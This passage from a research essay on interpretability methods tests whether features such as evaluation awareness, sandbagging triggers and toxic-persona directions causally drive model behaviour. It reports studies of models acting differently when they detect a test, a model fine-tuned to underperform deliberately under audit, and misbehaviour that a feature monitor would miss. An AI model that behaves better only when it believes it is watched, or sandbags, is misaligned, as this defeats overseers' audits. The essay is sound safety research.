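where x is an audit prompt, f is the activation of the "test" feature, and Y is now the rate of misbehaviour. Ordinary use depends on Y(x′, f(x′)) for an ordinary prompt x′. Steering changes the feature but leaves everything else about the audit in place, such as a fictional company or conveniently placed evidence of wrongdoing. The result is a combination that no ordinary prompt may produce, an artificial scene without the usual sign that it is artificial.

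A rise in misbehaviour therefore shows that good conduct on those audit prompts depended partly on what the vectors removed. This is a reason to distrust the unsteered score, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in deployment than its audits suggest, or recognising something suspicious may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case the same recognition would also protect it in deployment. thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out. One way would be to record the feature on realistic requests, including harmful ones. If it is active on the harmful requests even when nothing suggests a test, that would support the second explanation. If it is low on all of them, the steered audit is closer to ordinary conditions, provided that steering stopped at similarly low values.

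An audit that finds no change is also hard to interpret. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on awareness it did not mention. The feature may have persisted in another form. If a model could detect steering, as Fonseca Rivera's fine-tuned models can, the steering would itself be a sign of a test.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Unlike in the Claude audits, the correct result of steering was therefore known in advance. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model write code as it would in deployment, so steering can recover deployment behaviour in at least one case. The case is favourable, though, because the experimenters created the difference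 themselves and tied it to a clear cue.

The effect can even run the other way. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and counted how often they carried out harmful tasks. These are the results for tasks presented as real:

| Model | No steering | Towards test awareness | Away from test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
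| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Only Qwen3's results fit the usual worry that models hide bad behaviour when they are aware of a test. The other two models complied more when steered towards awareness, perhaps because a harmful task seems acceptable if it is only an exercise. So one can't assume that an unsteered audit errs towards making a model look safe.

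More recent work on Claude has relied more on reading the state than on changing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one staged conversation, an early version of the model supported an emotionally dependent user for many simulated months and behaved well. The tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. In other transcripts, the readouts were similar but the model misbehaved. Such readouts can show that the representation is present, but not whether the behaviour would change without it.

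The newest card still has the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a score meaning that test awareness shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

Changing the prompt avoids the problem of unreachable states. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Both versions of the task are real prompts, so the difference is a total effect that a user could reproduce. However, the result comes from a quick test in one obviously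 artificial environment, and the line may work as much by reminding the model to behave well as through any representation of being tested. Measuring the "test" feature on both versions, and then holding it at its original value while adding the line, would separate these explanations.

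## A test that joins the two kinds of evidence

Researchers can combine both kinds of evidence by adding a line to a prompt, then running the new prompt again with the feature held at its value from the original prompt. The first run shows how much the added line changes the feature and the output, and the second shows how much of the change in output depends on the feature. Because both runs use the same pair of prompts, the line's effect on the feature and the feature's effect on the output cannot occur on different inputs or at different activations, as they did in Miles's counterexamples.

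The full test adds controls to these runs. For example, a hypothetical model labels office messages "urgent" or "routine", and a researcher claims that a deadline in a message activates a deadline feature, which causes the model to answer "urgent".

### The procedure

1. State the behaviour, the population of inputs and the output measure, and fix the direction, the layer and the token position. Here these might be the model's label, English office messages, the log odds of "urgent" over "routine", and one layer at the last token of the message. Settling this in advance rules out a search through layers and measures until one gives the hoped-for result.

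2. Find exciting inputs by dataset search and input optimization, and write a matched control for each. "Please send the report by noon" might be paired with "Please send the report by email". Choose the inputs by feature activation, never by output, since otherwise the selection itself could produce the association with the behaviour. Matching rules out differences in length, tone and topic.

3. Confirm on fresh inputs. Someone who knows only the feature's description writes new messages with deadlines, along with near misses such as "The deadline passed last week". Record the feature activation and the log odds on all of them. This exposes a description that fits only the examples it came from, and it gives an unbiased measure of the total effect.

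4. Patch the feature's excited value into the control. If the log odds rise, later layers can use the feature. It isn't just a by-product that happens to accompany deadlines.

5. Hold the feature at its control value on the exciting input. If the log odds stay the same, the feature may be able to change the label, but deadlines don't need it to do so.

6. Stay within values that inputs reach. Steps 4 and 5 do this along the direction itself, since both values come from real prompts. The patched value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the state, so check whether later neurons leave their natural range, as Liu and Chen did. This reduces the risk that the effect depends on a state that no prompt produces.

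7. Compare the patch with random directions and with whole-state patching at the same site. Random directions show how much any edit of that size changes the output. Whole-state patching shows how much of the input's effect the network itself passes through the site.

8. Split the direction where the weights allow it. In the hidden layer of an MLP, patch only the part that the output matrix reads, and check that exciting inputs move that part. This can expose a direction like the one in the toy network, where the inputs moved one half and the output depended on the other. The residual stream has no single split of this kind, because many later components read it through different matrices.

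9. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on ordinary messages, where the feature has moderate values. Report the spread of effects and the share of messages on which the effect goes the wrong way. A mechanism that operates only on extreme or artificial prompts would fail here.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, calls for a similar pattern of results before anyone claims to have found a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

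### Matched controls

A patch can only detect parts of the computation that differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, because both prompts are English statements about a location. Patching from an Italian translation would instead find where the model represents the language. The control therefore determines what the claim is about. Using "by email" as the control for "by noon" tests for a deadline, while using "by Friday" tests how soon the deadline is.

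A control can easily change two things at once. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused that answer. The models saw multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In the control, the cue named a different wrong option, while the answer to be explained stayed the same. The two prompts therefore differed both in which option the expert had chosen and in whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

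Optimized prompts rarely have a natural counterpart for comparison. One option is to replace the token that contributes most to the activation. Another is to optimize a prompt of the same length for an unrelated feature, which shows how much of the effect comes from strange text in general.

### Comparison directions

A random direction is a weak control for a direction fitted to data. In Eftekharizadeh's strongest case, a direction fitted to the cue explained about 95% of the variation between paired prompts on new questions. Intervening on it changed the model's next-token predictions for the explanation more than intervening on a random direction that followed the same pattern of variation as the model's states. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue had named and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61% to 76%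 of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

An SAE feature has no labels to scramble, so a better control is another feature that is active at the same token with similar strength.

All these comparisons require edits of similar size, so Eftekharizadeh measured the size of every edit. Another model passed the test on one measure, but its edits along the cue direction and the control direction differed in size, and that difference could explain the result.

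Whole-state patching also needs a control, since copying in any state may disturb the output. When Eftekharizadeh copied the states of several components from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it, the output moved by 0.194 on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue. Copying them from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the cue named. In the example with office messages, the corresponding check is to copy the state from another message without a deadline.

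### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the researcher obtains these results, averaged over many pairs of messages. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Log odds of "urgent" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Control message | −1 | |
| Exciting message | 3 | +4 from the control |
| Control, with the whole state at the site copied from the exciting message | 2 | +3 |
| Control, with the deadline feature patched | 1 | +2 |
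| Exciting message, with the deadline feature held at its control value | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Control, with a random direction moved equally far | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Control, with a rival direction trained by DAS | 4 | +5 |

The total effect of 4 shows that adding a deadline changes the label. If the model chooses only between the two labels, the probability of "urgent" rises from 27% to 95%. Measuring this effect doesn't involve intervening on the feature, so the result would be the same if the feature did nothing.

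Whole-state patching gives 3, so copying this one site produces three quarters of the effect. The rest depends on other token positions. But patching one site mixes two prompts, so a site's effect isn't strictly a share of the total. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the whole state at two words of a film review moved one model's answer by about 120% of the total effect.

Patching the feature gives 2, half of the total effect and two thirds of what the site can pass on. To a first approximation, other directions at the site contribute the remaining 1. Patching the random direction gives only 0.1, so an edit of this size does little by itself. If the feature came from a fitted direction, the researcher would also need to patch a direction fitted to scrambled labels. If that direction gave 1.3, only 0.7 of the 2 would be specific to deadlines.

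Holding the feature at its control value on the exciting message removes 1.5 of the deadline's effect while everything else in the message stays in place. This 1.5 should be compared with the effect of copying the control's whole state into the exciting message, not with 3. The researcher would have to measure that effect separately.

A count of changed labels would miss this, because the patch changes the label from "routine" to "urgent" while the hold leaves it at "urgent". The unchanged label could suggest that the effect of deadlines doesn't depend on the feature.

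### Why the patch and the hold differ

The patch and the hold change the feature by the same amount, but the patch adds the feature's excited value to a message without a deadline, while the hold removes it from a message that still contains "by noon". The results differ, at 2 and 1.5 respectively, because the feature's contribution depends on the rest of the state.

In epidemiology, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the first quantity the pure natural indirect effect and the second the total natural indirect effect. The difference between them is the mediated interaction, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula. In the notation used earlier, with x as the control and x′ as the exciting message, it is:

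Y(x′, f(x′)) − Y(x, f(x′)) − Y(x′, f(x)) + Y(x, f(x)) = 3 − 1 − 1.5 + (−1) = −0.5

A negative value means that the feature adds less when the rest of the exciting message is present. For example, "by noon" may also activate a feature for times of day, and a later neuron may take in both signals and level off, so that once one is present, the other adds little. If the two signals simply added up, the patch and the hold would give the same result.

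Heimersheim and Nanda describe the extreme cases as logic gates. In an AND gate, the output rises only when both features are active, like the drug that works only with aspirin. Patching one feature then does nothing, but holding it removes the whole effect. In an OR gate, either feature is enough, as with backup heads, so patching one produces the whole effect and holding it removes nothing. The invented feature falls between these cases, somewhat closer to the OR gate.

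Some papers report the patch and others the hold, often under the same name. Vig and colleagues report the patch, while *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) reports the hold. Other papers call them denoising and noising, terms that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines by which input is the baseline. Reporting both is best, with an interval for the difference, because 2 and 1.5 could also differ by chance with few pairs.

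### The rival direction

The rival direction's effect of 5 exceeds both the 3 that the whole state transfers and the 4 that the deadline itself produces. It gives the patched control log odds of 4, higher than those of a message that really has a deadline. To a first approximation, the rest of the state would have to contribute −2 to bring the total down to 3. Training DAS to make the desired answer as likely as possible favours directions with effects this large, so the extra 2 isn't evidence that the rival represents deadlines better.

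Holding the rival at its control value would probably not expose the problem. A hold roughly undoes whatever the patch does, so the log odds on the exciting message would fall by about 5, to −2. Retraining with a different objective is more useful. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching at each site, the two effects ended up close in size. But that match would then result from the training, so it would no longer be evidence for the direction.

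An effect below 3 does not rule out that the original feature is misleading, since the misleading direction in the toy network had exactly the same effect as the whole state. The researcher still has to split the direction, if the site allows it, and repeat the test on ordinary messages. If the results hold up, the researcher can claim that the deadline feature mediates roughly 1.5 to 2 of the 4 units by which a deadline raises the log odds of "urgent". It would be too strong to claim that the model calls messages urgent because of this feature, since more than half of the effect remains when the feature is held fixed.

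### Optimizing a prompt towards a probe

An experiment in ContextBench came close to a combined test. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The model answered science questions wrongly whenever a system log at the start of the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. The researchers then used two methods to search for prompt openings that triggered this behaviour.

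In the first search, EPO raised the scores of wrong answers but never found a convincing audit log. Given an optimized opening among three real triggers, GPT-4o picked out the optimized one every time. The second search used linear probes, which are classifiers that project the model's state onto a learned direction. The probes were trained on examples of the trigger, and EPO then raised the projection onto a probe's direction. The resulting openings were much closer to real triggers and made the model underperform in nearly 100% of cases.

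The 0% for the first search measures how often it recovered the trigger, while the nearly 100% for the second measures how often it produced the behaviour. In related models that underperformed after a password, openings optimized for wrong answers caused some wrong answers without containing the full password. The probe's advantage may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest. The second search also required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

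Still, the result is better evidence than a list of inputs that excite the probe, because it includes the model's behaviour. It establishes that searching along the probe's direction leads to prompts that make the model underperform, but not that the direction causes the underperformance. The probe learned to recognise audit logs, so text that excites it will tend to resemble audit logs, and the model may respond to this text through other directions.

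The missing step is to intervene on the direction. Most importantly, the experimenters could run the optimized openings again while holding the projection at its value on a harmless opening. If the model went back to answering correctly, that would show that its underperformance depends on the direction. They could also patch the projection's value on an optimized opening into the harmless one, to test whether the direction is enough on its own to cause underperformance. Graham and colleagues report neither experiment.

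Openings of the same length optimized for an unrelated direction would also be a useful control. Some of the openings the experimenters found by optimizing the output worked by distracting the model, for instance with another question or an instruction to name all the letters of the alphabet. The probe's openings look less like distractions, but this control would measure how many wrong answers come from distraction alone.

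### Evidence and the claims it supports

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and assessed the evidence for each claim separately instead of grading each paper as a whole. The table below does the same for the combined test. Each sentence in the table applies only to the prompts, site and output measure that the researcher tested.

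| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The top corpus examples share a theme | These texts excite the feature. |
| The description also predicts activations on fresh inputs and near misses | Inputs that fit this description tend to excite the feature. |
| Changing one property of matched inputs changes the activation | This property of the input drives the feature. |
| Prompts optimized for the feature produce the behaviour, without any intervention on the feature | Searching for inputs that excite this feature finds prompts that produce the behaviour. |
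| Steering changes the output more than good controls do | Adding this vector changes the behaviour. |
| Inputs drive the feature, and steering beyond its natural range changes the output | Inputs drive the feature, and a large enough push along it changes the output. |
| A patch at natural values works, but the hold removes nothing | The feature can change the output, but these inputs don't need it to. |
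| The hold removes part of the effect, but the patch does nothing | The input's effect depends on this feature together with something else in the input. |
| A learned direction has an effect where whole-state patching has none | An edit along this direction can control the output at this site. |
| Patch and hold both work, beat the controls and stay within the whole-state effect | The results fit mediation by this feature, but a route that inputs do not use could still explain them. |
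| The same, and the part that later layers read also responds to inputs, with similar results on ordinary text | The feature mediates a stated part of the input's effect in this population. |
| Patch and hold both fail | These experiments have not established a role for the feature. |

The last row follows Eftekharizadeh, who treats a failed test as "not established" and not as evidence of absence. The model might use another subspace, another site or a nonlinear code that the intervention did not change.

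If a researcher can't split the direction, and in the residual stream they usually can't, they have to rely on the other checks for the second-to-last row. Whole-state patching, natural activity in later neurons and consistent results on ordinary text make a hidden route less likely but don't rule it out, so a claim based on them should mention this uncertainty.

### Is the standard too strict for practical use?

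Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a certain output may not care how the model normally produces it. Joshi and colleagues discuss a movement called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable success on a task rather than by how well they explain the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can be useful for control even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. They also advise against running every control for every claim. If the claim is only that a vector steers the model, steering results with good controls and measurements of side effects are enough.

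The case is different when someone relies on the feature in new situations. Suppose a company monitors the deadline feature to predict which messages the model will label "urgent". If the feature affects the label only when someone patches it, the model can label a message "urgent" through another mechanism while the monitor shows nothing unusual. Joshi and colleagues argue that stating the causal claim precisely helps predict when a success will carry over to new conditions.

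Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip the test. The comparison with whole-state patching that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts, with no gradients. Searching for inputs takes longer. One step of EPO took Graham and colleagues about a second on a 2-billion-parameter model, so their 150 steps from each of three starting texts take about eight minutes per feature. That is too slow for every feature of a large SAE but fast enough for the few that a paper's conclusions depend on. Writing good matched controls probably takes more work than running the patching comparison or the input search.

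A stronger form of the complaint is that the test will reject true claims. None of Eftekharizadeh's three main models passed. A model passed only if the control's effect was less than half of the cue direction's effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. When effects are small, noise alone can cause a failure, and the threshold of one half is partly arbitrary. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting the size of each effect with its uncertainty instead of only a pass or fail. Readers who need only a rough indication can then accept a wider margin than those who rely on the result for safety.

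### Features spread over many directions

The test could also miss a concept that the model represents along many directions. Suppose ten perpendicular directions carry the deadline signal, and each adds 0.2 to the log odds. Together they add 2, but any one of them would be hard to distinguish from a random direction with an effect of 0.1.

The procedure still works if the researcher patches all ten directions together. If h is the state on the control, h′ the state on the exciting input, and d₁ to d₁₀ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then:

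new state = h + Σ (dᵢ · h′ − dᵢ · h) × dᵢ

The hold is the same operation with the prompts swapped. The controls become random ten-dimensional subspaces, with edits of the same size, and whole-state patching is still the reference. The objection therefore applies to tests of single directions, but not to the combined test.

Larger subspaces give a training method more room to find an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. In a task with twenty possible names, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that no single direction just before the output exceeded the total effect in any model, but DAS with 16 or more dimensions exceeded it every time. A subspace that contains every dimension reproduces whole-state patching, so matching the effect of whole-state patching becomes less informative as the subspace grows. Researchers should therefore report the effect at several sizes and prefer the smallest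 subspace that accounts for most of it on new prompts.

The input side needs more adjustment because a subspace has many possible targets, whereas a single direction has only one activation to raise. Eftekharizadeh's cues could name any of up to seven options, and the 20 development questions included 14 different pairs of original and changed option. A single direction fitted to all of these pairs failed on new questions. Eftekharizadeh instead estimated one vector per option and used the difference between two vectors as the direction for changing one option into the other. Input optimization could use the same differences as targets. Raising the length of the projection onto the subspace would be a poor substitute because it would not specify which option the prompt should represent.

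Some concepts may not fit any fixed subspace, for example if the model represents them along different directions in different contexts. The researcher can then test a separate direction for each group of prompts, provided that the groups are fixed before the interventions. If that also fails, whole-state patching can still show that a site carries the input's effect, but this supports only a claim about the site, not about a feature.

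## Three features held against the combined test

Published work on a feature usually completes only some steps of the combined test. Three well-known cases differ in which steps they complete: the curve detectors in an image classifier, a direction in GPT-2 that carries the position of a name, and the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, respond to curves, each at its own range of orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying these neurons for *Curve Detectors* and did most of their detailed work on neuron 379.

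Every image that Cammarata and colleagues optimized to excite a curve neuron contained curves, even when they also rewarded differences between the images. If the neurons had responded equally strongly to something else, such as faces, this reward should have produced some faces. The images also contained unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve. The researchers list several possible explanations, for example that wheels have spokes and clocks have marks along their rims, but don't settle on one.

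Dataset search alone could have been misleading. Many of the photographs that most excited neuron 379 showed clocks, so someone who read only the top examples might have called it a clock detector. To find out what in a photograph mattered, the experimenters used the fact that the neuron's value before its ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below:

value = bias + Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

Each product wᵢ × aᵢ is the exact contribution of one lower neuron. To visualize these contributions, the experimenters optimized images to excite the lower neurons that had contributed most. The images contained curves, so the neuron was responding to curves in the photographs rather than to the clocks themselves.

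Nick Cammarata also sorted over 800 photographs from across the neuron's activation range by hand, without seeing their activations. Photographs with a clear curve at the right orientation tended to have high activations, and those with a curve turned by more than 45 degrees had low ones. Some photographs labelled as unrelated still excited the neuron, but many of these turned out to contain faint curves.

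However, the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the weighted total. They treat this share as a rough measure of influence on the network. This assumes that later layers respond in proportion to the activation, which the researchers did not measure.

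Drawn curves gave the cleanest evidence, because the experimenters could change one property at a time. The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Two straight lines meeting at an angle activated the neuron less, and the activation rose as the corner became rounder. Colour made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron responds less consistently than the optimized images suggest.

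Cammarata and colleagues claim causality in the sense that the neurons respond to curves rather than something that merely accompanies them. The drawings support this well. But the claim covers only the input's effect on the feature, and none of these experiments changed a neuron or measured the classifier's output.

Later work examined how the network builds the neurons. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these hand-written neurons with the natural ones and found similar responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. A badly wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have produced a working copy, although a different mechanism could give similar responses.

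Replacement weights can also test how the curve neurons affect the output. The test compares the classifier's accuracy with the natural neurons, with the hand-written ones, and with zeros in their place. If the hand-written neurons restore most of the accuracy lost with zeros, they supply most of what later layers need. Neurons that respond similarly to drawn curves may still fail to restore it, because photographs contain colours and textures that simple drawings lack.

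Olah does report that ablating a different feature, the neuron that detects right-facing animal heads and necks, made the network misclassify animals that face right. Similarly, zeroing the curve neurons for one orientation should lower accuracy more on photographs that depend on curves at that orientation than on rotated copies of the same photographs. Neighbouring curve neurons respond to overlapping ranges of orientations, so the experimenter would also have to zero those in case they compensate.

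### The position direction in GPT-2

Interventions came first in the second case. In GPT-2 small's name-identification task, the name movers rely on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues, who found the misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP, also looked for a direction that really carries the signal. They searched the residual stream at the last token just after layer 8, and obtained two candidates:

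- The DAS direction comes from training on the model's output, with no information about the heads.
- The gradient direction is the one along which a small change in the state most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They averaged it over many prompts and three heads. It requires no training on the output.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in this space. Two methods that use different information therefore found similar directions.

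The patches again copied activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch shifts the model towards the wrong name.

| Copied from the other prompt | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
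| Only the part of it that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 2.2% | 0% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the ignored part barely reduces the effect of either direction, but it cut the effect of the misleading MLP direction from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching the whole state also has a large effect here, whereas copying the whole MLP layer did not produce the intended effect.

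The split required prior knowledge, because the later heads together read the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore used only the three name movers that earlier work had identified. These heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions, in which a random direction would have about half its length (√(192/768) = 0.5). The DAS direction has 91% of its length there and the gradient direction 98%. Researchers can't make this split for a behaviour with no known circuit.

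Makelov and colleagues then checked which components write to the DAS direction by projecting the output of every attention head and MLP at the last token onto it. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 already known to send the position signal gave different values for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP did not, but when they patched the misleading direction inside it, its output moved along nearly the same residual-stream direction. The misleading patch therefore works by making the MLP imitate the position signal, which it does not ordinarily send.

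The experiment includes both the patch and the hold, because copying prompt A's value into prompt B is the same as running B with the feature held at its value from A. The experimenters did this in both directions but report one average, so readers can't tell whether the results differed between directions.

The DAS direction has 1.14 times the effect of the whole state. Makelov and colleagues suggest that it has a larger effect than the gradient direction because it also reaches other heads, such as the backups. The whole state reaches the same heads, so this can't explain why the DAS direction has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS training favours large effects, which probably explains the excess. A 100-dimensional DAS subspace at the same site had an effect of 190%, about 1.5 times that of the whole state. The gradient direction is better evidence on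 this point because nobody trained it to change the output and it still has 90% of the whole-state effect.

The effects also generalized to new sentences. DAS trained on two sentence templates and was tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. This precaution mattered because a direction trained on only two names did much better on its own training sentences than on the full test set.

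Finally, Makelov and colleagues searched ordinary web text for passages with very high or low activation along the direction, and looked at how ablating it changed the name movers' attention and the predicted word. They give representative examples but no overall rates, so we don't know how reliably the direction plays the same role in other text. The table also has no random directions for comparison, although the ignored parts serve a similar purpose. Optimized prompts would be useful because they might reveal other kinds of text where the model uses the same signal.

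### The toxic persona feature

In the third case, the model's training changes instead of its prompt. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after such fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features. One of them, the toxic persona feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would misbehave.

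Wang and colleagues found that the texts that activate this feature include quotes from morally questionable characters, which fits the idea that fine-tuning makes the assistant act like such a character. OpenAI summarised the finding in causal terms, writing that a misaligned persona feature "mediates" emergent misalignment. "Mediates" is a stronger claim than "controls", and later studies make it possible to examine the difference.

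Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on harmless advice from the same field, such as medicine. For each SAE feature, they averaged the activation over 44 prompts and subtracted:

shift = average activation in the harmful copy − average activation in the harmless copy

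The harmless copy is a matched control, so comparing against it cancels out changes that come from training on medical text in general. Most of the 200 features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to alignment. The experimenters read the feature descriptions, which are mostly based on inputs that activate the features, and chose about 30 features per model for steering. They used the steering strength that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent, and counted the misaligned answers among 240 responses to eight open-ended questions.

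| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Steering with chosen features, average | Steering with random features from the same 200, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% to 27.5% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% to 27.1% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% to 26.7% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The random features are a strong control because fine-tuning had shifted them too. Vetter and colleagues tried extra strengths for promising features. This gave those features a small advantage, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Three of the four Llama features that worked had also appeared in an earlier study that selected features differently.

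How much training had changed a feature did not predict how well steering with it worked. Descriptions of what activates a feature were a better guide, but only about a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment, so steering was still necessary to find the ones that worked.

In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, one feature activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The steered model generated descriptions of itself as a harmful assistant and cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that the plans were hypothetical.

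The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it exceeds the total effect to explain, 35%, and so can't be a simple share of it. The push may have raised the feature more than fine-tuning does, or other effects of fine-tuning may counteract the feature. A proper patch would raise the feature in the harmless copy only to its value in the harmful copy. The corresponding hold would lower it in the harmful copy to its value in the harmless one. Since the two copies write different answers, the experimenter would run both on the same text and transfer the value token by token.

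Vetter and colleagues also steered the harmful copies away from misalignment. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in all three fields. But the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably reduce it. A feature can therefore be sufficient to cause misbehaviour without being necessary for the misbehaviour that fine-tuning produced.

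OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that become less active after harmful fine-tuning. Restoring many of them made the model behave well again, but steering with them had limited ability to cause misalignment. OpenAI suggests that persona features drive the misbehaviour while these features protect against it. If so, fine-tuning works through at least two kinds of feature, and testing only the toxic persona feature would miss part of the effect.

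### Changing the feature during training

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, intervened while the model was learning to misbehave. They used a persona direction derived from behaviour, not OpenAI's SAE feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their results:

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misalignment without it | Misalignment with it | Random direction instead |
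|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the direction, low-rank fine-tuning | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Ablating the direction, full fine-tuning | 21.4% | 9.8% | No real change |
| Steering away from the direction, full fine-tuning | About 24% | About 51% | Lower |

Ablation comes closest to the missing step of holding the direction fixed. It removed about two thirds of the misalignment in one setting and just over half in the other, which suggests that much, but not all, of training's effect depends on this direction. In the low-rank case, the model still learned the narrow coding skill, so ablation did not simply stop it from learning.

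The last row seems to contradict the others, because steering away from the persona more than doubled the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that ablation sets the activation to zero, while steering keeps pushing it further negative. The misalignment may have increased because training adjusted the weights to counteract this constant push. Suppose training favours an activation of 3 and steering subtracts 5. The weights can then learn to produce 8, which remains when the steering stops. They can't counteract ablation this way, because it gives zero whatever the weights produce.

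These experiments cover one family of models, and some use a single training run, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models or runs. The result for steering away comes from one comparison.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether training on texts that excite the features can cause the misbehaviour. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each excited the features that had worked in steering. The top documents included many stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

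Training on text that strongly activates the feature therefore does not necessarily make the model activate it when answering questions. Training on a story about a villain may mainly affect how the model continues stories, while training on a villainous answer affects how it responds to users. The wording of model-written text could also matter, and Vetter and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

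*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a further part of the explanation, that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. It suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each persona. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards a bad persona could happen without the wider damage.

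### Which evidence corrected which

| | Curve detectors | Position direction | Toxic persona and similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that came first | Optimized images and photographs | Patching and gradients | Changes in activation after fine-tuning |
| Test on new cases | Drawn curves, including near misses | New names and an unseen template | Eight open-ended questions, in several models |
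| Intervention on the feature | None in *Curve Detectors* | Patch and hold, averaged together | Steering in both directions, and ablation of a related direction during training |
| Main reference for the size of the effect | None | Whole-state patching | Misalignment after harmful fine-tuning |
| Strongest claim | Curves at particular orientations excite these neurons. | On these sentences, the direction carries most of the position signal that passes through the last token. | Pushing these features up or down can change how often a model misbehaves. |

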